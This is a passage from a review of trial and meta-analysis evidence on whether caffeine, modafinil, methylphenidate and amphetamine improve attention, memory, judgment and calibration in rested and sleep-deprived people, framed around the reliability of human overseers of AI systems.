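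Modafinil's negative result for sustained attention is just as fragile, because it depends on one experiment with 23 people by Ikeda and colleagues. Without that experiment, the estimate becomes 0.05, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.32. Roberts and colleagues report in their summary that modafinil improved performance in that experiment, so the minus sign may come from how they coded the score. Either way, the result is not good evidence that modafinil harms vigilance.

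Amphetamine has the same overall estimate as methylphenidate, 0.21, but a much wider interval, which includes both zero and an effect twice as large as methylphenidate's average. Results also differed greatly across the ten amphetamine studies, so the drug's average effect is still uncertain. Roberts and colleagues conclude that amphetamine produces no improvement and "can probably be ruled out of future investigation", but their data do not support so firm a conclusion.

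Much of the disagreement comes from a single experiment on vigilance. Dolder and colleagues gave 24 people 40 mg of amphetamine and tested them on the Mackworth clock, in which people watch a pointer move in regular steps and report the occasional double step. The improvement was so large that leaving out this experiment reduces the estimated effect of amphetamine on sustained attention from 1.08 to 0.38. The smaller estimate is statistically significant (0.04 to 0.72) because the two remaining studies found similar effects. An effect of about 0.4 would match methylphenidate's and is more believable than one above 1.

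### Where other analyses agree and disagree

Modafinil's average effect is little disputed. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (Kredlow et al., 2019) combined 19 placebo-controlled trials in people who were not sleep-deprived and found an effect of 0.10 (Hedges' g, an SMD with a small correction for sample size), with an interval from 0.05 to 0.15. It found no significant difference between abilities, which is another reason to distrust the high figure for memory updating. Nor did it matter whether people took 100 or 200 mg, or whether they had a psychiatric condition. If the inverted U were steep, we might expect doubling the dose to change the average, although gains for some people could cancel losses for others.

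An earlier review by Repantis and colleagues (2010) found that modafinil improved attention in rested people. Roberts and colleagues attribute the difference from their own findings partly to newer data and partly to the older review's broad categories, which did not separate different kinds of attention and memory.

The analyses differ more on memory. Ilieva and colleagues covered 48 studies with 1,409 participants and pooled amphetamine with methylphenidate. The effect on inhibitory control was 0.20, close to the estimate from Roberts and colleagues. The effect on working memory was 0.13, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.27. When participants had to remember material they had learned, the effect was 0.20 if they were tested within half an hour and 0.45 if they were tested between an hour and a week later.

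Ten of the 11 studies behind that last figure used amphetamine, the drug for which Roberts and colleagues found a recall effect of −0.10. But Roberts and colleagues had only three amphetamine studies of recall, which relied heavily on immediate tests such as repeating a string of digits. Ilieva and colleagues included several studies that tested people's memory for words a day or more after they learned them. Stimulants may do little to help people take in information but help the brain store it afterwards (consolidation). That would be more useful to someone learning a new field than to someone watching a live stream of actions.

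However, the six largest effects on delayed memory all came from one laboratory, which gave low doses to all-male groups. Studies from other laboratories mostly used higher doses, included women and found smaller effects. Dose, sex, laboratory and length of delay varied together, so nobody can tell from these data which mattered.

Repantis, Bovy and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, tested methylphenidate, modafinil and caffeine with the same set of tasks, which removes some of the differences between studies. Each man in their pilot trial took a placebo and one of the three drugs. Methylphenidate reduced self-reported fatigue and improved memory 24 hours after learning, which fits the idea that stimulants help consolidation. Caffeine improved sustained attention, and modafinil had no significant effect on any measure.

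Roberts and colleagues found that methylphenidate improved sustained attention, with a pooled effect of 0.42, but Repantis and colleagues did not find an improvement. Ilieva and colleagues left sustained attention out of their analysis, so their results can't resolve the disagreement. The Repantis study was a small pilot that could easily have missed a real effect of 0.4, so it doesn't refute the pooled figure, but it is a reason not to treat that figure as established.

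### Small trials and missing results

Trials of these drugs are usually too small to detect the effects they are looking for. In a crossover trial, the number of participants needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect is roughly

n ≈ 7.84 × 2(1 − r) / SMD²

where r is the correlation between a person's scores on the two days. With r = 0.7, a trial needs about 30 people to detect an effect of 0.42 and about 120 to detect one of 0.2. Most of the crossover trials in Roberts and colleagues' analysis had between 10 and 40.

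Small trials also overstate the benefits they detect. With 20 participants and the same correlation, a result is statistically significant only if the observed effect is about 0.36 or more. If the true effect is 0.1, every trial of that size that reports a significant benefit overstates it by a factor of at least three. Significant results are also more likely to be published, so these overestimates inflate the published averages.

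Ilieva and colleagues checked for publication bias with a method called trim and fill. It checks whether small studies with poor results seem to be missing, adds imaginary ones to balance the published studies, and recalculates the average. The working memory effect fell from 0.13 to 0.06, the effect on memory soon after learning from 0.20 to 0.12, and the effect on delayed memory from 0.45 to 0.26. Only the delayed memory effect remained statistically significant. The effect on inhibitory control did not change. The method can over-correct when studies differ for real reasons, as the delayed memory studies may well do, so 0.26 is perhaps a cautious estimate.

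Roberts and colleagues found no statistically significant sign of publication bias for modafinil or methylphenidate, but the test they used often misses such bias. They also had to leave out 22 published papers that lacked the necessary data, because the papers' researchers did not supply it. Many of these papers reported no effect, and Roberts and colleagues think including them might have lowered the average effects.

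Most of the missing results on working memory suggest little or no effect, but those on sustained attention are mixed and could move the estimates in either direction. Johnson and colleagues found that amphetamine improved performance on a rapid visual monitoring task. Baranski and colleagues found that modafinil helped people detect repeated numbers but did not make them more accurate in a reaction test. Elliott and colleagues found that methylphenidate had no effect on sustained attention.

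### Caffeine in rested people

Caffeine is the one drug in this group that many overseers already take. The newest pooled estimate comes from *Acute caffeine intervention and cognitive performance* (Niu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which combined 14 trials with 250 participants and found an effect of 0.41, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.55. Caffeine seemed to improve reaction time more than accuracy, although the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.08). It would be a mistake to apply the figure directly to professional reviewers, because nobody in the analysis was older than 20 and about half the participants were athletes.

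Evidence on adults is harder to summarise. *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy* covers trials that gave rested people between 50 and 600 mg of caffeine, but the reviewers could not calculate a common effect size because the trials' methods varied so much. In *Consumption of caffeine-containing beverages improves sustained attention and alertness*, Jiannine, Holen and colleagues (2026) gave 116 people either an energy drink or a plain drink with 200 mg of caffeine, and both groups did better on a vigilance test afterwards. Neither group took a placebo, so practice or the expectation of feeling more alert could explain some or all of the improvement.

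Withdrawal is a problem even in placebo-controlled trials. The brain adapts to daily caffeine, and regular drinkers who stop tend to become tired and slow, usually within 12 to 24 hours. Researchers commonly ask volunteers to avoid caffeine before the test. A regular drinker on placebo may then perform below their normal level, and the trial measures

observed effect = gain above normal + loss from withdrawal

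If caffeine withdrawal lowers scores by 0.3 and caffeine raises them 0.1 above normal, a trial that tests people in withdrawal will measure a benefit of 0.4. A reviewer who drinks coffee every morning would gain only 0.1, and possibly nothing if they have become fully tolerant.

Participants had gone without caffeine for at least 12 hours in ten of the 14 trials that Niu and colleagues combined, and for at least 24 hours in eight of those ten. Niu and colleagues argue that withdrawal is less of a problem in young people, and they found no sign that usual intake changed caffeine's effect. But only seven trials reported usual intake, so the analysis could easily have missed a difference.

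Experiments comparing light and heavier caffeine users have had inconsistent results. *Caffeine intake modulates the functioning of the attentional networks* found that caffeine reduced how much a warning signal sped up responses in moderate users at rest, but in light users it did so only during exercise. An earlier experiment found the opposite effect in light users.

Caffeine withdrawal could also distort trials of prescription stimulants, since methylphenidate might only be relieving the withdrawal. However, Ilieva and colleagues found that effects were no larger in studies that restricted caffeine.

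### Single doses and young volunteers

Nearly all of this research measures the effects of a single dose over a few hours, but an overseer who relied on a drug would take it on most working days. When a study gave the drug repeatedly, Roberts and colleagues used only the first day's results, to match the other studies. For the same reason, Ilieva and colleagues excluded the one repeated-dose study they found. With regular use, tolerance could reduce the benefit, or people could learn when a dose helps them, and these analyses can't show which is more likely. *Caffeine as a Modulator in Oncology* does describe a small trial of repeated use, in which 20 young adults took caffeine or a placebo for ten days. Daily caffeine changed their brain activity during working memory tasks but did not improve their scores.

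The volunteers were also young. The average age in Roberts and colleagues' groups of trials ranged from about 23 to 28, so the results may apply to recent graduates employed to rate outputs, but they are weak evidence about a senior safety officer of 55. Dopamine signalling weakens with age, so on the inverted U model older people might have more to gain. But the little evidence that Roberts and colleagues cite on this is not encouraging. In a 2004 trial by Randall and colleagues, rested middle-aged volunteers became worse at switching from one rule to another after taking modafinil.

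## Do the same drugs improve judgment on hard problems?

Nobody has yet shown convincingly that stimulants improve healthy people's judgment on hard problems. In the most relevant experiments, people who had taken one of these drugs mostly spent longer on each problem without getting better results overall. The experiments used knapsack-packing problems, chess games and a mock exam, so they are only a rough guide to how a drug would affect someone reviewing an AI system's code or deciding whether to release the system.

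### Why gains on simple tests may not carry over

Most of the pooled effects in the last section come from short tests that isolate one ability, such as watching for a signal or recalling a list of words. Complex work draws on many abilities at once, which dilutes a gain in any one of them. Suppose a drug raises sustained attention by 0.42 standard deviations, the pooled estimate for methylphenidate, and that attention has a correlation of 0.3 with skill at code review. (The 0.3 is invented.) If the correlation exists only because attention helps people review code, the expected gain in reviewing is

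0.42 × 0.3 ≈ 0.13

The gain would probably be smaller than this, because part of such a correlation would have other causes, such as conscientious people doing well at both. The drug might also help or harm other abilities that reviewers need, so the calculation is only a starting point.

The link between these drugs and better judgment is weaker still when judgment depends on expertise. Mihailov and Savulescu (2018), in *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*, describe research on what distinguishes strong chess players from weak ones. When researchers place the pieces at random, experts remember the position no better than anyone else. They don't look much further ahead than weaker players either. Their advantage comes mainly from thousands of familiar patterns in long-term memory, which let them ignore most of the board. Taking a drug doesn't give a player those patterns. Mihailov and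 Savulescu contrast this with endurance sport, where raising the blood's capacity to carry oxygen improves race times fairly directly.

They perhaps go too far in treating general ability as almost irrelevant to expertise, since they also cite studies in which chess skill correlates with IQ. But they mention two experiments in which methylphenidate made people worse at complicated tasks. In one it disrupted how people divided their attention between relevant and irrelevant features of a display, and in the other it lowered their performance in a demanding video game.

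Students with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder show a similar gap between attention and achievement. Stimulants reduce their symptoms, but *Attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) stimulant medications as cognitive enhancers* (Advokat and Scheithauer, 2013) reports substantial evidence that the drugs don't improve their academic performance.

### Packing a knapsack

Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, tested the drugs on the knapsack task, where systematic thinking helps. People see a set of items, each with a weight and a value, and try to choose the most valuable combination that stays within a weight limit. Twelve items allow 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, and each extra item doubles the number, so people can't check them all.

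A natural shortcut is the greedy method, which takes items in order of value per unit of weight until nothing else fits. It often fails. Suppose the limit is 10, item A weighs 6 and is worth 9, and items B and C each weigh 5 and are worth 7. The greedy method takes A first because it has the best ratio, then has no room for another item and ends with 9. The best answer is B and C, worth 14. Bowman and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by how many items a person must place correctly before the greedy method can complete the best answer. The difficulty is one in this example and ranged from zero to four in their experiment.

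Forty volunteers aged 18 to 35 each came to four sessions at least a week apart. At each session they took one of four capsules, in random order: 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine (a form of amphetamine), 200 mg of modafinil or a placebo. Ninety minutes later they tried eight knapsack problems twice, with up to four minutes for each attempt. The screen added up the weights and values, so they had little arithmetic to do, and nobody told them whether their answers were right.

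Participants found the best combination in 50.3% of attempts. With the three drugs pooled, their effect on this rate was slightly negative and not statistically significant (p = 0.11). The published coefficient, a change of −0.16 in the log odds of success, means that someone who solves 50% of problems on placebo would solve about 46% on a drug. Working back from the p-value gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 41% to 51%, which nearly rules out a useful average improvement. The interval is probably too narrow, though, because the statistical model let people differ in skill but not in their response to the drugs.

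When people missed the best combination, they also fell further short of it on the drugs. The loss in value was statistically significant (p = 0.02) but tiny, apparently about 0.3% of the best possible total.

People put in much more effort on methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine. They spent 29 more seconds on each problem with methylphenidate and 19 more with dextroamphetamine, and they added or removed items six or seven more times. The increases on modafinil, about 9 seconds and two moves, were not statistically significant. On methylphenidate, people spent nearly as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones after a placebo.

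The average gain in value per move also fell on all three drugs, by about as much as if the problems had become 1.5 points harder on the difficulty scale. Some of this fall occurs simply because people who make more moves and end with the same total must gain less per move. Better evidence of poorer thinking is that people on the drugs put fewer of the right items in their first full knapsack (p = 0.003), before the extra moves could matter much. Bowman and colleagues conclude that people searched more persistently but less systematically.

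Their most worrying result for expert overseers is an extreme form of baseline dependence. People whose moves gained more than average on placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, and vice versa. The correlation between a person's standing on placebo and on the drug was −0.43 for methylphenidate, −0.55 for modafinil and −0.21 for dextroamphetamine.

The reversal may not be so complete. Ordinary day-to-day variation would normally only weaken the link between a person's scores on two days. But it could make the link negative if the model's drug scores measured each person's change from placebo rather than their level on the drug, and the description of the model does not quite rule this out. Bowman and colleagues also had no separate baseline session. And people who responded well to methylphenidate tended to respond badly to dextroamphetamine, which is odd for two drugs that act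 in similar ways.

The experiment has other limits. Forty people are enough to detect a large change in time spent, but too few to establish who benefits. Bowman and colleagues made no predictions in advance and chose the statistical models that best fitted the data, so a p-value of 0.02 is weaker evidence than it would be in a trial with a fixed plan. Each volunteer took each drug once, at a dose near the top of the usual medical range, and none had used psychiatric drugs before. The experiment therefore can't show whether a regular user on a smaller dose would learn to work more systematically.

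The volunteers also took standard tests, including tests of working memory and reaction time. Neither their scores nor the drugs' effects on those scores predicted how the drugs would affect their knapsack performance. A study of 40 people could easily miss a weak relationship, but this is direct evidence that we should be cautious about applying simple test results to harder work.

Overseers face problems a little like this one. For example, a code reviewer with an hour and a long list of changed files has to choose the set most worth reading. If the knapsack results carry over, a stimulant would make the reviewer open more files but choose them less well.

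### Chess against the clock

Chess is closer to professional work because players bring years of knowledge to it. Franke and colleagues (2017) tested 39 male players with official ratings. McClain (2017) reported the trial for a chess audience in *Proven*. On each of four days, players took two doses of modafinil (200 mg each), methylphenidate (20 mg each), caffeine (200 mg each) or a placebo, and played twenty games against a computer program set to match their strength. Players had 15 minutes per game and the program had six.

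Across all 3,059 games, none of the drugs improved the players' scores. On every drug, players thought for longer and lost more games by running out of time. When the researchers excluded the games lost on time, which left 2,876, and controlled for how long games lasted, players scored significantly higher on modafinil and methylphenidate than on placebo.

Accounts of the size of this gain vary. *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play* (2017), a press release from the European College of Neuropsychopharmacology, reports a gain of about 0.05 points a game for each drug, where a win counts as one point. McClain reports improvements of 15% for modafinil and 13% for methylphenidate. These two accounts agree if players scored roughly 0.35 points a game on placebo. Mihailov and Savulescu put the gain at 3 to 4 percentage points.

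The dispute is about whether the researchers should have dropped the losses on time. Random assignment makes the drug days and placebo days comparable as long as the analysis includes every game. The drugs themselves caused extra losses on time, so removing those games removes more bad results from the drug days than from the placebo days. Suppose a player scores 40 points in 100 games with or without a drug, but runs out of time in 3 games on placebo and in 7 on the drug. Without those games, his score is

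placebo: 40/97 ≈ 41.2%

drug: 40/93 ≈ 43.0%

The drug now appears to add 1.8 percentage points, although he won no extra games with it. The 3 and the 7 are invented, but they fit the trial overall, in which 183 of the 3,059 games (6%) ended in a loss on time. Excluding those losses could therefore explain much of the reported gain, though perhaps not all of it. Several of McClain's readers objected on similar grounds, and one added that players tend to run out of time in difficult positions, which they would often have lost anyway. Controlling for the length of games has the same weakness, because the drugs lengthened the games too.

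The trial's registration, which Syfrah (2013) reproduces, lists wins, losses and draws as the main outcome and time taken as secondary. The drugs did not improve the registered main outcome.

The exclusion can be defended as a way to test whether the drugs improve play when the clock doesn't matter. That is a sensible question, and the researchers had no obvious wish to find a benefit, since they had expected the drugs to make play worse, according to Mainz University Medical Center's *The influence of stimulants on performance when playing chess*. But the right way to answer the question is to give people longer games. Klaus Lieb, who led the trial with Franke, told McClain that the games had been too quick and that other researchers would need to replicate the result.

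Franke and colleagues suggest that players calculated more thoroughly because they became more able or more willing to spend time on a decision. They do not think the drugs improved the quality of thought per minute. Mihailov and Savulescu accept that the players slowed down, mostly between moves 11 and 25, but see this as better control over the urge to reply quickly. They note that coaches already teach beginners to take their time, and that masters, unlike the amateurs in the trial, know how to use their time. They also say caffeine did as well as modafinil. But in the adjusted analysis, caffeine's benefit was smaller and not statistically significant.

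Other trials have found that modafinil slows people down. Mohamed and Lewis (2014), in *Modafinil Increases the Latency of Response in the Hayling Sentence Completion Test*, gave it to healthy volunteers who had to supply the last word of a sentence. The volunteers answered more slowly and no more accurately. *Effects of modafinil on non-verbal cognition, task enjoyment and creative thinking* reports that modafinil improved spatial planning but lengthened response times in the tests of planning and decision-making.

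Whether slower decisions would help an overseer depends on who sets the pace. A safety officer with a week to decide on a release loses little by thinking for another hour. But a reviewer with a queue, who spends five minutes on each item, gets through 48 items in four hours. If a drug makes them 10% slower, they get through only about 44. To find as many faults as before, they must then catch a larger share of the faults in the items they read, for example 77% instead of 70%.

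People who approve requests out of habit might gain the most from slowing down. Many of the testers who approved the dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment would perhaps have refused it after a few more seconds' thought. But a short forced delay before they can click approve would also slow them down, without drugs.

### Studying for an exam

Overseers often have to absorb unfamiliar material and then reason about it. Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025), in *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, gave 75 university students a similar task. The students had 35 minutes to study four short texts on subjects such as naval warfare and Norse settlements, and took an exam on them 24 hours later. Some questions asked for facts, and others required inferences from the texts.

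One group took 20 mg of methylphenidate before studying and a placebo before the exam. Another took them in the reverse order, and the remaining students took a placebo both times. The table gives the average scores, with the standard error of each total in brackets.

| Group | Students | Facts (of 24) | Inference, multiple choice (of 24) | Inference, written answers (of 24) | Total (of 72) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
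| Placebo both days | 25 | 13.1 | 13.5 | 11.2 | 37.8 (1.75) |
| Drug before studying | 24 | 14.8 | 12.7 | 11.9 | 39.4 (2.20) |
| Drug before the exam | 26 | 14.6 | 13.5 | 12.8 | 40.9 (1.63) |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Sambeth and colleagues conclude that methylphenidate does not improve exam performance. Their data can't support such a firm statement. The students who took the drug before the exam scored 3.1 points more than the placebo group. The standard error of that difference is

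√(1.75² + 1.63²) ≈ 2.39

and the 95% confidence interval is

3.1 ± 1.96 × 2.39, or about −1.6 to 7.8 points

We can calculate the effect size from the standard deviation, which is the standard error multiplied by the square root of the number of students. This is 1.75 × √25 ≈ 8.8 for the placebo group and 1.63 × √26 ≈ 8.3 for the other group, or about 8.5 combined. The effect size is 3.1 / 8.5 ≈ 0.36, with an interval from about −0.19 to 0.91. The trial is compatible with slight harm, no effect, or a benefit larger than almost any other in this literature.

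For the students who took the drug before studying, the same calculation gives an effect of 0.16 and an interval from about −0.40 to 0.73. That interval includes the pooled estimates of 0.43 for recall and 0.45 for delayed memory, so the exam result is consistent with both.

A trial that compares separate groups needs roughly

n ≈ 15.7 / SMD²

people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect. For an effect of 0.36 that is about 120 per group, nearly five times as many as Sambeth and colleagues had. With their numbers, the chance of detecting such an effect was only about one in four.

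They also report a Bayes factor of 0.026 for the total score, which would usually mean that the data are about 38 times as likely if the drug had no effect as if it had one. That is hard to reconcile with so wide an interval. The Bayes factor depends on which effect sizes are treated as plausible beforehand, and if the calculation assumes very large effects, a moderate effect will count as evidence of no effect. The pass rates don't resolve this, because they add up to 27 students in the group of 26 and show most of the placebo group failing despite an average grade well above the pass mark.

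The scores by question type are too uncertain to rely on. Both drug groups did a little better than placebo on factual questions, but neither did better on multiple-choice inference questions. If that pattern were real, it would suggest that methylphenidate helps people remember what they read more than it helps them reason about it. But the students who took the drug before the exam scored 1.6 points higher on the written inference questions, which doesn't fit that pattern.

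### Planning and decision-making

Planning and decision-making tests fall somewhere between simple laboratory tasks and real problems. *Neurocognitive enhancement or impairment?* (Marraccini, Weyandt and colleagues, 2016) pooled the few placebo-controlled trials that gave healthy adults methylphenidate or amphetamine before such tests.

The decision-making test was the Iowa Gambling Task. People draw cards from four decks and must learn that the decks with the biggest wins also have the biggest losses, so the decks with smaller wins pay more in the end. The pooled effect of stimulants on how often people chose well was −0.19 (interval −0.56 to 0.18), based on two studies with 44 people in total.

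The planning studies used the Tower of London, a task in which people work out how to rearrange coloured balls in as few moves as possible. Stimulants had an effect of 0.05 on accuracy (−0.19 to 0.29) in two studies with 79 people, one of which tested only elderly men. Three studies found no clear change in how long people took to plan.

Marraccini and colleagues had more data on two other abilities. Across eight studies with 345 people, stimulants improved accuracy on a speeded test of matching symbols to digits, with an effect of 0.28 (0.08 to 0.49). Six studies with 337 people tested whether stimulants make people persist with a rule after it has stopped working, and the effect was almost exactly zero (−0.10 to 0.10). That is mildly reassuring, because an overseer who can't abandon a first impression is dangerous. Bowman and colleagues' volunteers were less systematic on the drugs, but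 that is a different problem from rigidity.

Marraccini and colleagues conclude that stimulants may speed up accurate processing "without impeding other areas of cognition". That conclusion is fair for rigid thinking but much too confident for decision-making, where the interval includes a loss of half a standard deviation. They acknowledge that there were few studies, and that in one of the two gambling studies, people who started with low scores tended to improve while those who started with high scores tended to get worse.

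### Do the drugs make people overconfident?

An overseer also needs to know when they might be wrong, because that is when they should ask for help. A simple measure of overconfidence is

average stated confidence − share of answers that are correct

A reviewer who is on average 90% sure and right 75% of the time is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

Extra confidence can cancel out an improvement in accuracy. Suppose a reviewer makes 20 mistakes in 100 decisions but refers the 30 doubtful cases to a colleague, who corrects the 12 mistakes among them. Eight mistakes get through. Now suppose a drug prevents two of the 20 mistakes but makes the reviewer more confident in every decision, so they refer only 20 cases, which contain 8 of the remaining 18 mistakes. Ten mistakes now get through, although the reviewer's own decisions have improved.

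The evidence that these drugs can make people overconfident comes mostly from tired people on modafinil. In a 1997 trial, Baranski and Pigeau kept volunteers awake for a long period and compared how well they thought they were doing with how well they did. Volunteers on placebo got worse at the tasks but judged their performance about as accurately as before, and so did volunteers on amphetamine. Volunteers on modafinil overestimated their performance, most of all two to four hours after a dose.

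Later studies of sleep-deprived people also suggest that modafinil may cause overconfidence, though the evidence is less clear. In *Effects of modafinil on simulator driving and self-assessment of driving*, modafinil somewhat improved the driving of sixteen people who had stayed awake overnight, but the researchers warned that it might also make drivers overconfident. *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil's effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation* reports that participants tended to think it safer to fly an aircraft on modafinil than on placebo. They may have been right, since modafinil did improve their vigilance. More troublingly, their ratings of their own performance tracked their reaction times on placebo but not on modafinil. This might not mean that modafinil impaired their self-assessment, because if it kept everyone's reactions fairly quick, there would have been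 less variation for the ratings to track.

Modafinil does not seem to make rested people more confident in their own performance. *Modafinil enhances cognitive, but not emotional conflict processing* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in which 72 healthy men took 200 mg of modafinil or a placebo and judged how well they had performed. Modafinil improved their performance but did not change their confidence. Li told Dolan (2020), in *Neuroscience study indicates the narcolepsy drug modafinil enhances cognitive control*, that the result suggests the drug does more than make people feel sure of themselves. An earlier trial by Baranski and colleagues, which used a higher dose, also found no change in rested volunteers' confidence. Both trials used simple tasks with clear right answers, on which people can often sense a mistake. An overseer judging whether an AI system's long argument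 is sound has fewer clues that they have made one.

The pattern is partly reversed for amphetamine. Tired volunteers who took it in Baranski and Pigeau's trial judged their own performance well, but rested people may not. *Enhancement stimulants* describes a placebo-controlled trial of Adderall, a mixture of amphetamine salts, that was large enough to detect medium-sized effects. The researchers found no effect on any of their many measures of memory, creativity and other abilities. Yet the participants reported that the drug had enhanced their thinking, according to *Neurocognitive, Autonomic, and Mood Effects of Adderall*, which attributes this to a placebo effect. The drug may instead have made them feel more energetic, which they mistook for thinking better.

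## Can drugs keep tired overseers reliable, and at what cost?

Caffeine, modafinil and amphetamine can each restore much of the alertness people lose by staying awake. The effect usually lasts a few hours. The drugs do less for complex thinking and can make it harder to sleep afterwards. An organisation that can plan ahead will usually do better to change its rota, but a drug can still help in an unexpected emergency.

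### What people lose without sleep

*Sleep deprivation* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two processes that affect night workers. Pressure to sleep builds for as long as someone stays awake. Separately, the body clock lowers alertness in the small hours, even in people who slept well during the day. Both affect an overseer who got up at 8 a.m. and is still watching an AI agent at 4 a.m.

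Sleep loss impairs sustained attention most. Lim and Dinges (2010) combined 70 studies of people who had stayed awake for up to two days. Lapses, in which a person fails to respond promptly to a simple signal, worsened by about 0.8 standard deviations. Accuracy on reasoning tests fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. *Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance* reports the same pattern after repeated short nights and after one long spell awake. It also reports that harder memory tasks suffered no more than easy ones. Simple attention also showed the largest effect in *Quantifying Cognitive Impairment After Sleep Deprivation at Different Times of Day*, which used very short smartphone tasks.

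Sleep loss also weakens the ability to hold back an automatic response, which matters to anyone who approves requests out of habit. In *Sleep deprivation effects on basic cognitive processes*, accuracy on a test of this ability fell from 93.8% to 87.5% after 24 hours awake, so mistakes doubled. Accuracy returned to 93.9% after one night's sleep. Participants showed no significant loss in short-term storage or in switching between rules.

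Sleep loss also impairs new learning. The meta-analyses in *Sleep Deprivation and Memory* found that missing sleep before learning something reduced later memory of it by 0.62 standard deviations, while missing sleep afterwards reduced it by 0.28. An overseer who reads up on an unfamiliar system after a sleepless night will probably remember less of what they read.

People vary widely around these averages. In *Acute sleep deprivation disrupts emotion, cognition, inflammation, and cortisol*, average reaction time rose from 286 to 316 milliseconds, an effect size of 0.45, but lapses and working memory scores did not get significantly worse. The standard deviation of reaction times rose from 28 to 75 milliseconds, which suggests some volunteers slowed down a lot and others hardly at all. The volunteers had already taken the tests once when rested, so practice may have hidden part of the decline.

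The small effect on reasoning is only partly reassuring. Laboratory reasoning tests are short and have clear rules, and a tired person can often make an extra effort for ten minutes. A tired safety officer deciding whether to shut down a system has to sustain that effort for longer and also notice which facts are relevant.

### Why restoration has more room to work

A drug can help a tired person more than a rested one simply because the tired person has more to regain. If sleep loss lowers performance by L and a drug recovers a fraction f of the loss, then

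gain from the drug = fL

remaining deficit = (1 − f)L

A large effect in a sleep-deprivation trial doesn't mean the drug makes someone fit for duty. Suppose sleep loss lowers someone's sustained attention by 0.8 standard deviations and a drug restores half of that. The gain of 0.4 is about the same as the best estimate for methylphenidate in rested people and more than three times modafinil's overall effect in them, but the person is still 0.4 below their normal level.

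### Trials in sleep-deprived people

The most useful comparison of the three drugs is a trial by Wesensten and colleagues (2005). They kept 48 healthy young adults awake for 85 hours. After 64 hours, each person took 600 mg of caffeine, 20 mg of dextroamphetamine, 400 mg of modafinil or a placebo, with 12 people in each group. All three drugs improved alertness and response speed on a vigilance test, and they worked about equally well for roughly two to four hours. Caffeine and modafinil also helped with some more complex tasks, while dextroamphetamine seemed to make people worse at others.

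The evidence that modafinil works better than caffeine is weak. Wesensten and colleagues (2002) compared the two drugs and reported that their effects were comparable and that both worked better than a placebo. Al-Shargie and colleagues describe the same trial, in 50 healthy people, as finding that 200 mg and 400 mg of modafinil worked better than 600 mg of caffeine.

A newer study also seems to favour modafinil. Shao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Caffeine and modafinil counteract sleep deprivation through distinct neurocognitive pathways*, kept 14 young men awake for 36 hours on two occasions, three weeks apart. The men took 400 mg of modafinil, split into two doses, on one occasion and the same amount of caffeine on the other. Their working memory test was a five-minute 2-back task with shapes. On modafinil, accuracy rose from 89.8% when rested to 94.1% when sleep-deprived. On caffeine,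 it fell from 92.6% to 89.8%, but the fall was not statistically significant.

Shao and colleagues conclude that modafinil raised working memory above its normal level, but their design can't show this. Nobody took a placebo, so practice might explain the improvement. The men took the rested test at 8 a.m. and the later one at 8 p.m., a time of day when the body clock usually supports alertness. They had also started from a lower score in the modafinil session, before taking any drug. The contrast between the drugs is

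(94.1 − 89.8) − (89.8 − 92.6) = 7.1 percentage points

and 2.8 of those points come from the difference in starting scores. The study gives some reason to think modafinil protects working memory better than caffeine does, but a placebo-controlled trial would have to confirm it.

Military researchers have tested modafinil on pilots in flight simulators. Al-Shargie and colleagues summarise three such trials, with 10, 6 and 18 pilots, in which doses of 100 or 200 mg helped tired pilots feel more alert. Pilots' own ratings are a weak measure, since modafinil may make tired people overconfident. But Caldwell and colleagues (2004), who kept ten pilots awake for 37 hours, also recorded how accurately they flew. Compared with when the pilots were rested, accuracy worsened by about 27% on modafinil and by more than 80% without it.

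In a trial that kept volunteers awake for 50 hours, they chewed gum containing 200 mg of caffeine four times a night while special glasses tracked their eyes for signs of drowsiness. *Caffeine may disrupt the impact of real-time drowsiness on cognitive performance* reports that the caffeine reduced sleepiness only modestly but substantially improved vigilance and decisions about procedures, and that it helped most on the more complex tasks. If this is right, a person may be able to work acceptably while still feeling and looking tired.

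But the sample was tiny. *Synchronized drowsiness monitoring and simulated driving performance data under 50-hr sleep deprivation*, which appears to describe driving data from the same experiment, lists five people on caffeine and six on placebo. With groups that small, a study can reliably detect only effects of about 1.7 standard deviations or more, and one or two unusually resilient people in the caffeine group could have produced much of the difference. The caffeine group also took 800 mg a night, twice the daily amount that regulators generally consider safe for healthy adults.

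Evidence about real mistakes at work is scarce. The Cochrane review *Caffeine for the prevention of injuries and errors in shift workers* (Ker et al., 2010) found 13 trials. None measured injuries and only two measured errors. In those two trials, people made fewer errors on caffeine than on placebo, and caffeine improved attention and memory in some of the others. Most participants were in their twenties, and many of the trials only simulated shift work.

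Most of these experiments also keep people awake for much longer than a night shift does. Wingelaar-Jagt, Bottenheft and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of modafinil and caffeine on night-time vigilance of air force crewmembers*, tested volunteers who had been awake for a median of 17 hours. When they planned the trial, the effect of a single dose of modafinil after such a short time awake was still unknown. An overseer on a normal night shift probably has less to regain than the pilots did, because 17 hours awake impairs people less than 37.

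### After several short nights

Caffeine is less dependable when someone sleeps too little night after night. Doty and colleagues (2017) limited 48 people to five hours in bed for five nights and gave them either 200 mg of caffeine or a placebo twice a day. Caffeine improved performance at first but stopped helping after three nights. Fan and colleagues warn that it may worsen sleepiness and attention beyond that point.

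*Caffeine improves reaction time, vigilance and logical reasoning during extended periods* seems to contradict this, because caffeine gum kept working in people with little opportunity to sleep. But people in that trial took 800 mg in each 24 hours, twice the dose that Doty and colleagues used, and the trial covered only three nights, so it doesn't show whether a large dose would still work on the fourth and fifth.

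This makes caffeine less useful to a team handling a long incident. Coffee may well help the team through the first night, but after several days the same amount may do little more than keep people awake when they have a chance to sleep.

### Drugs that act on orexin

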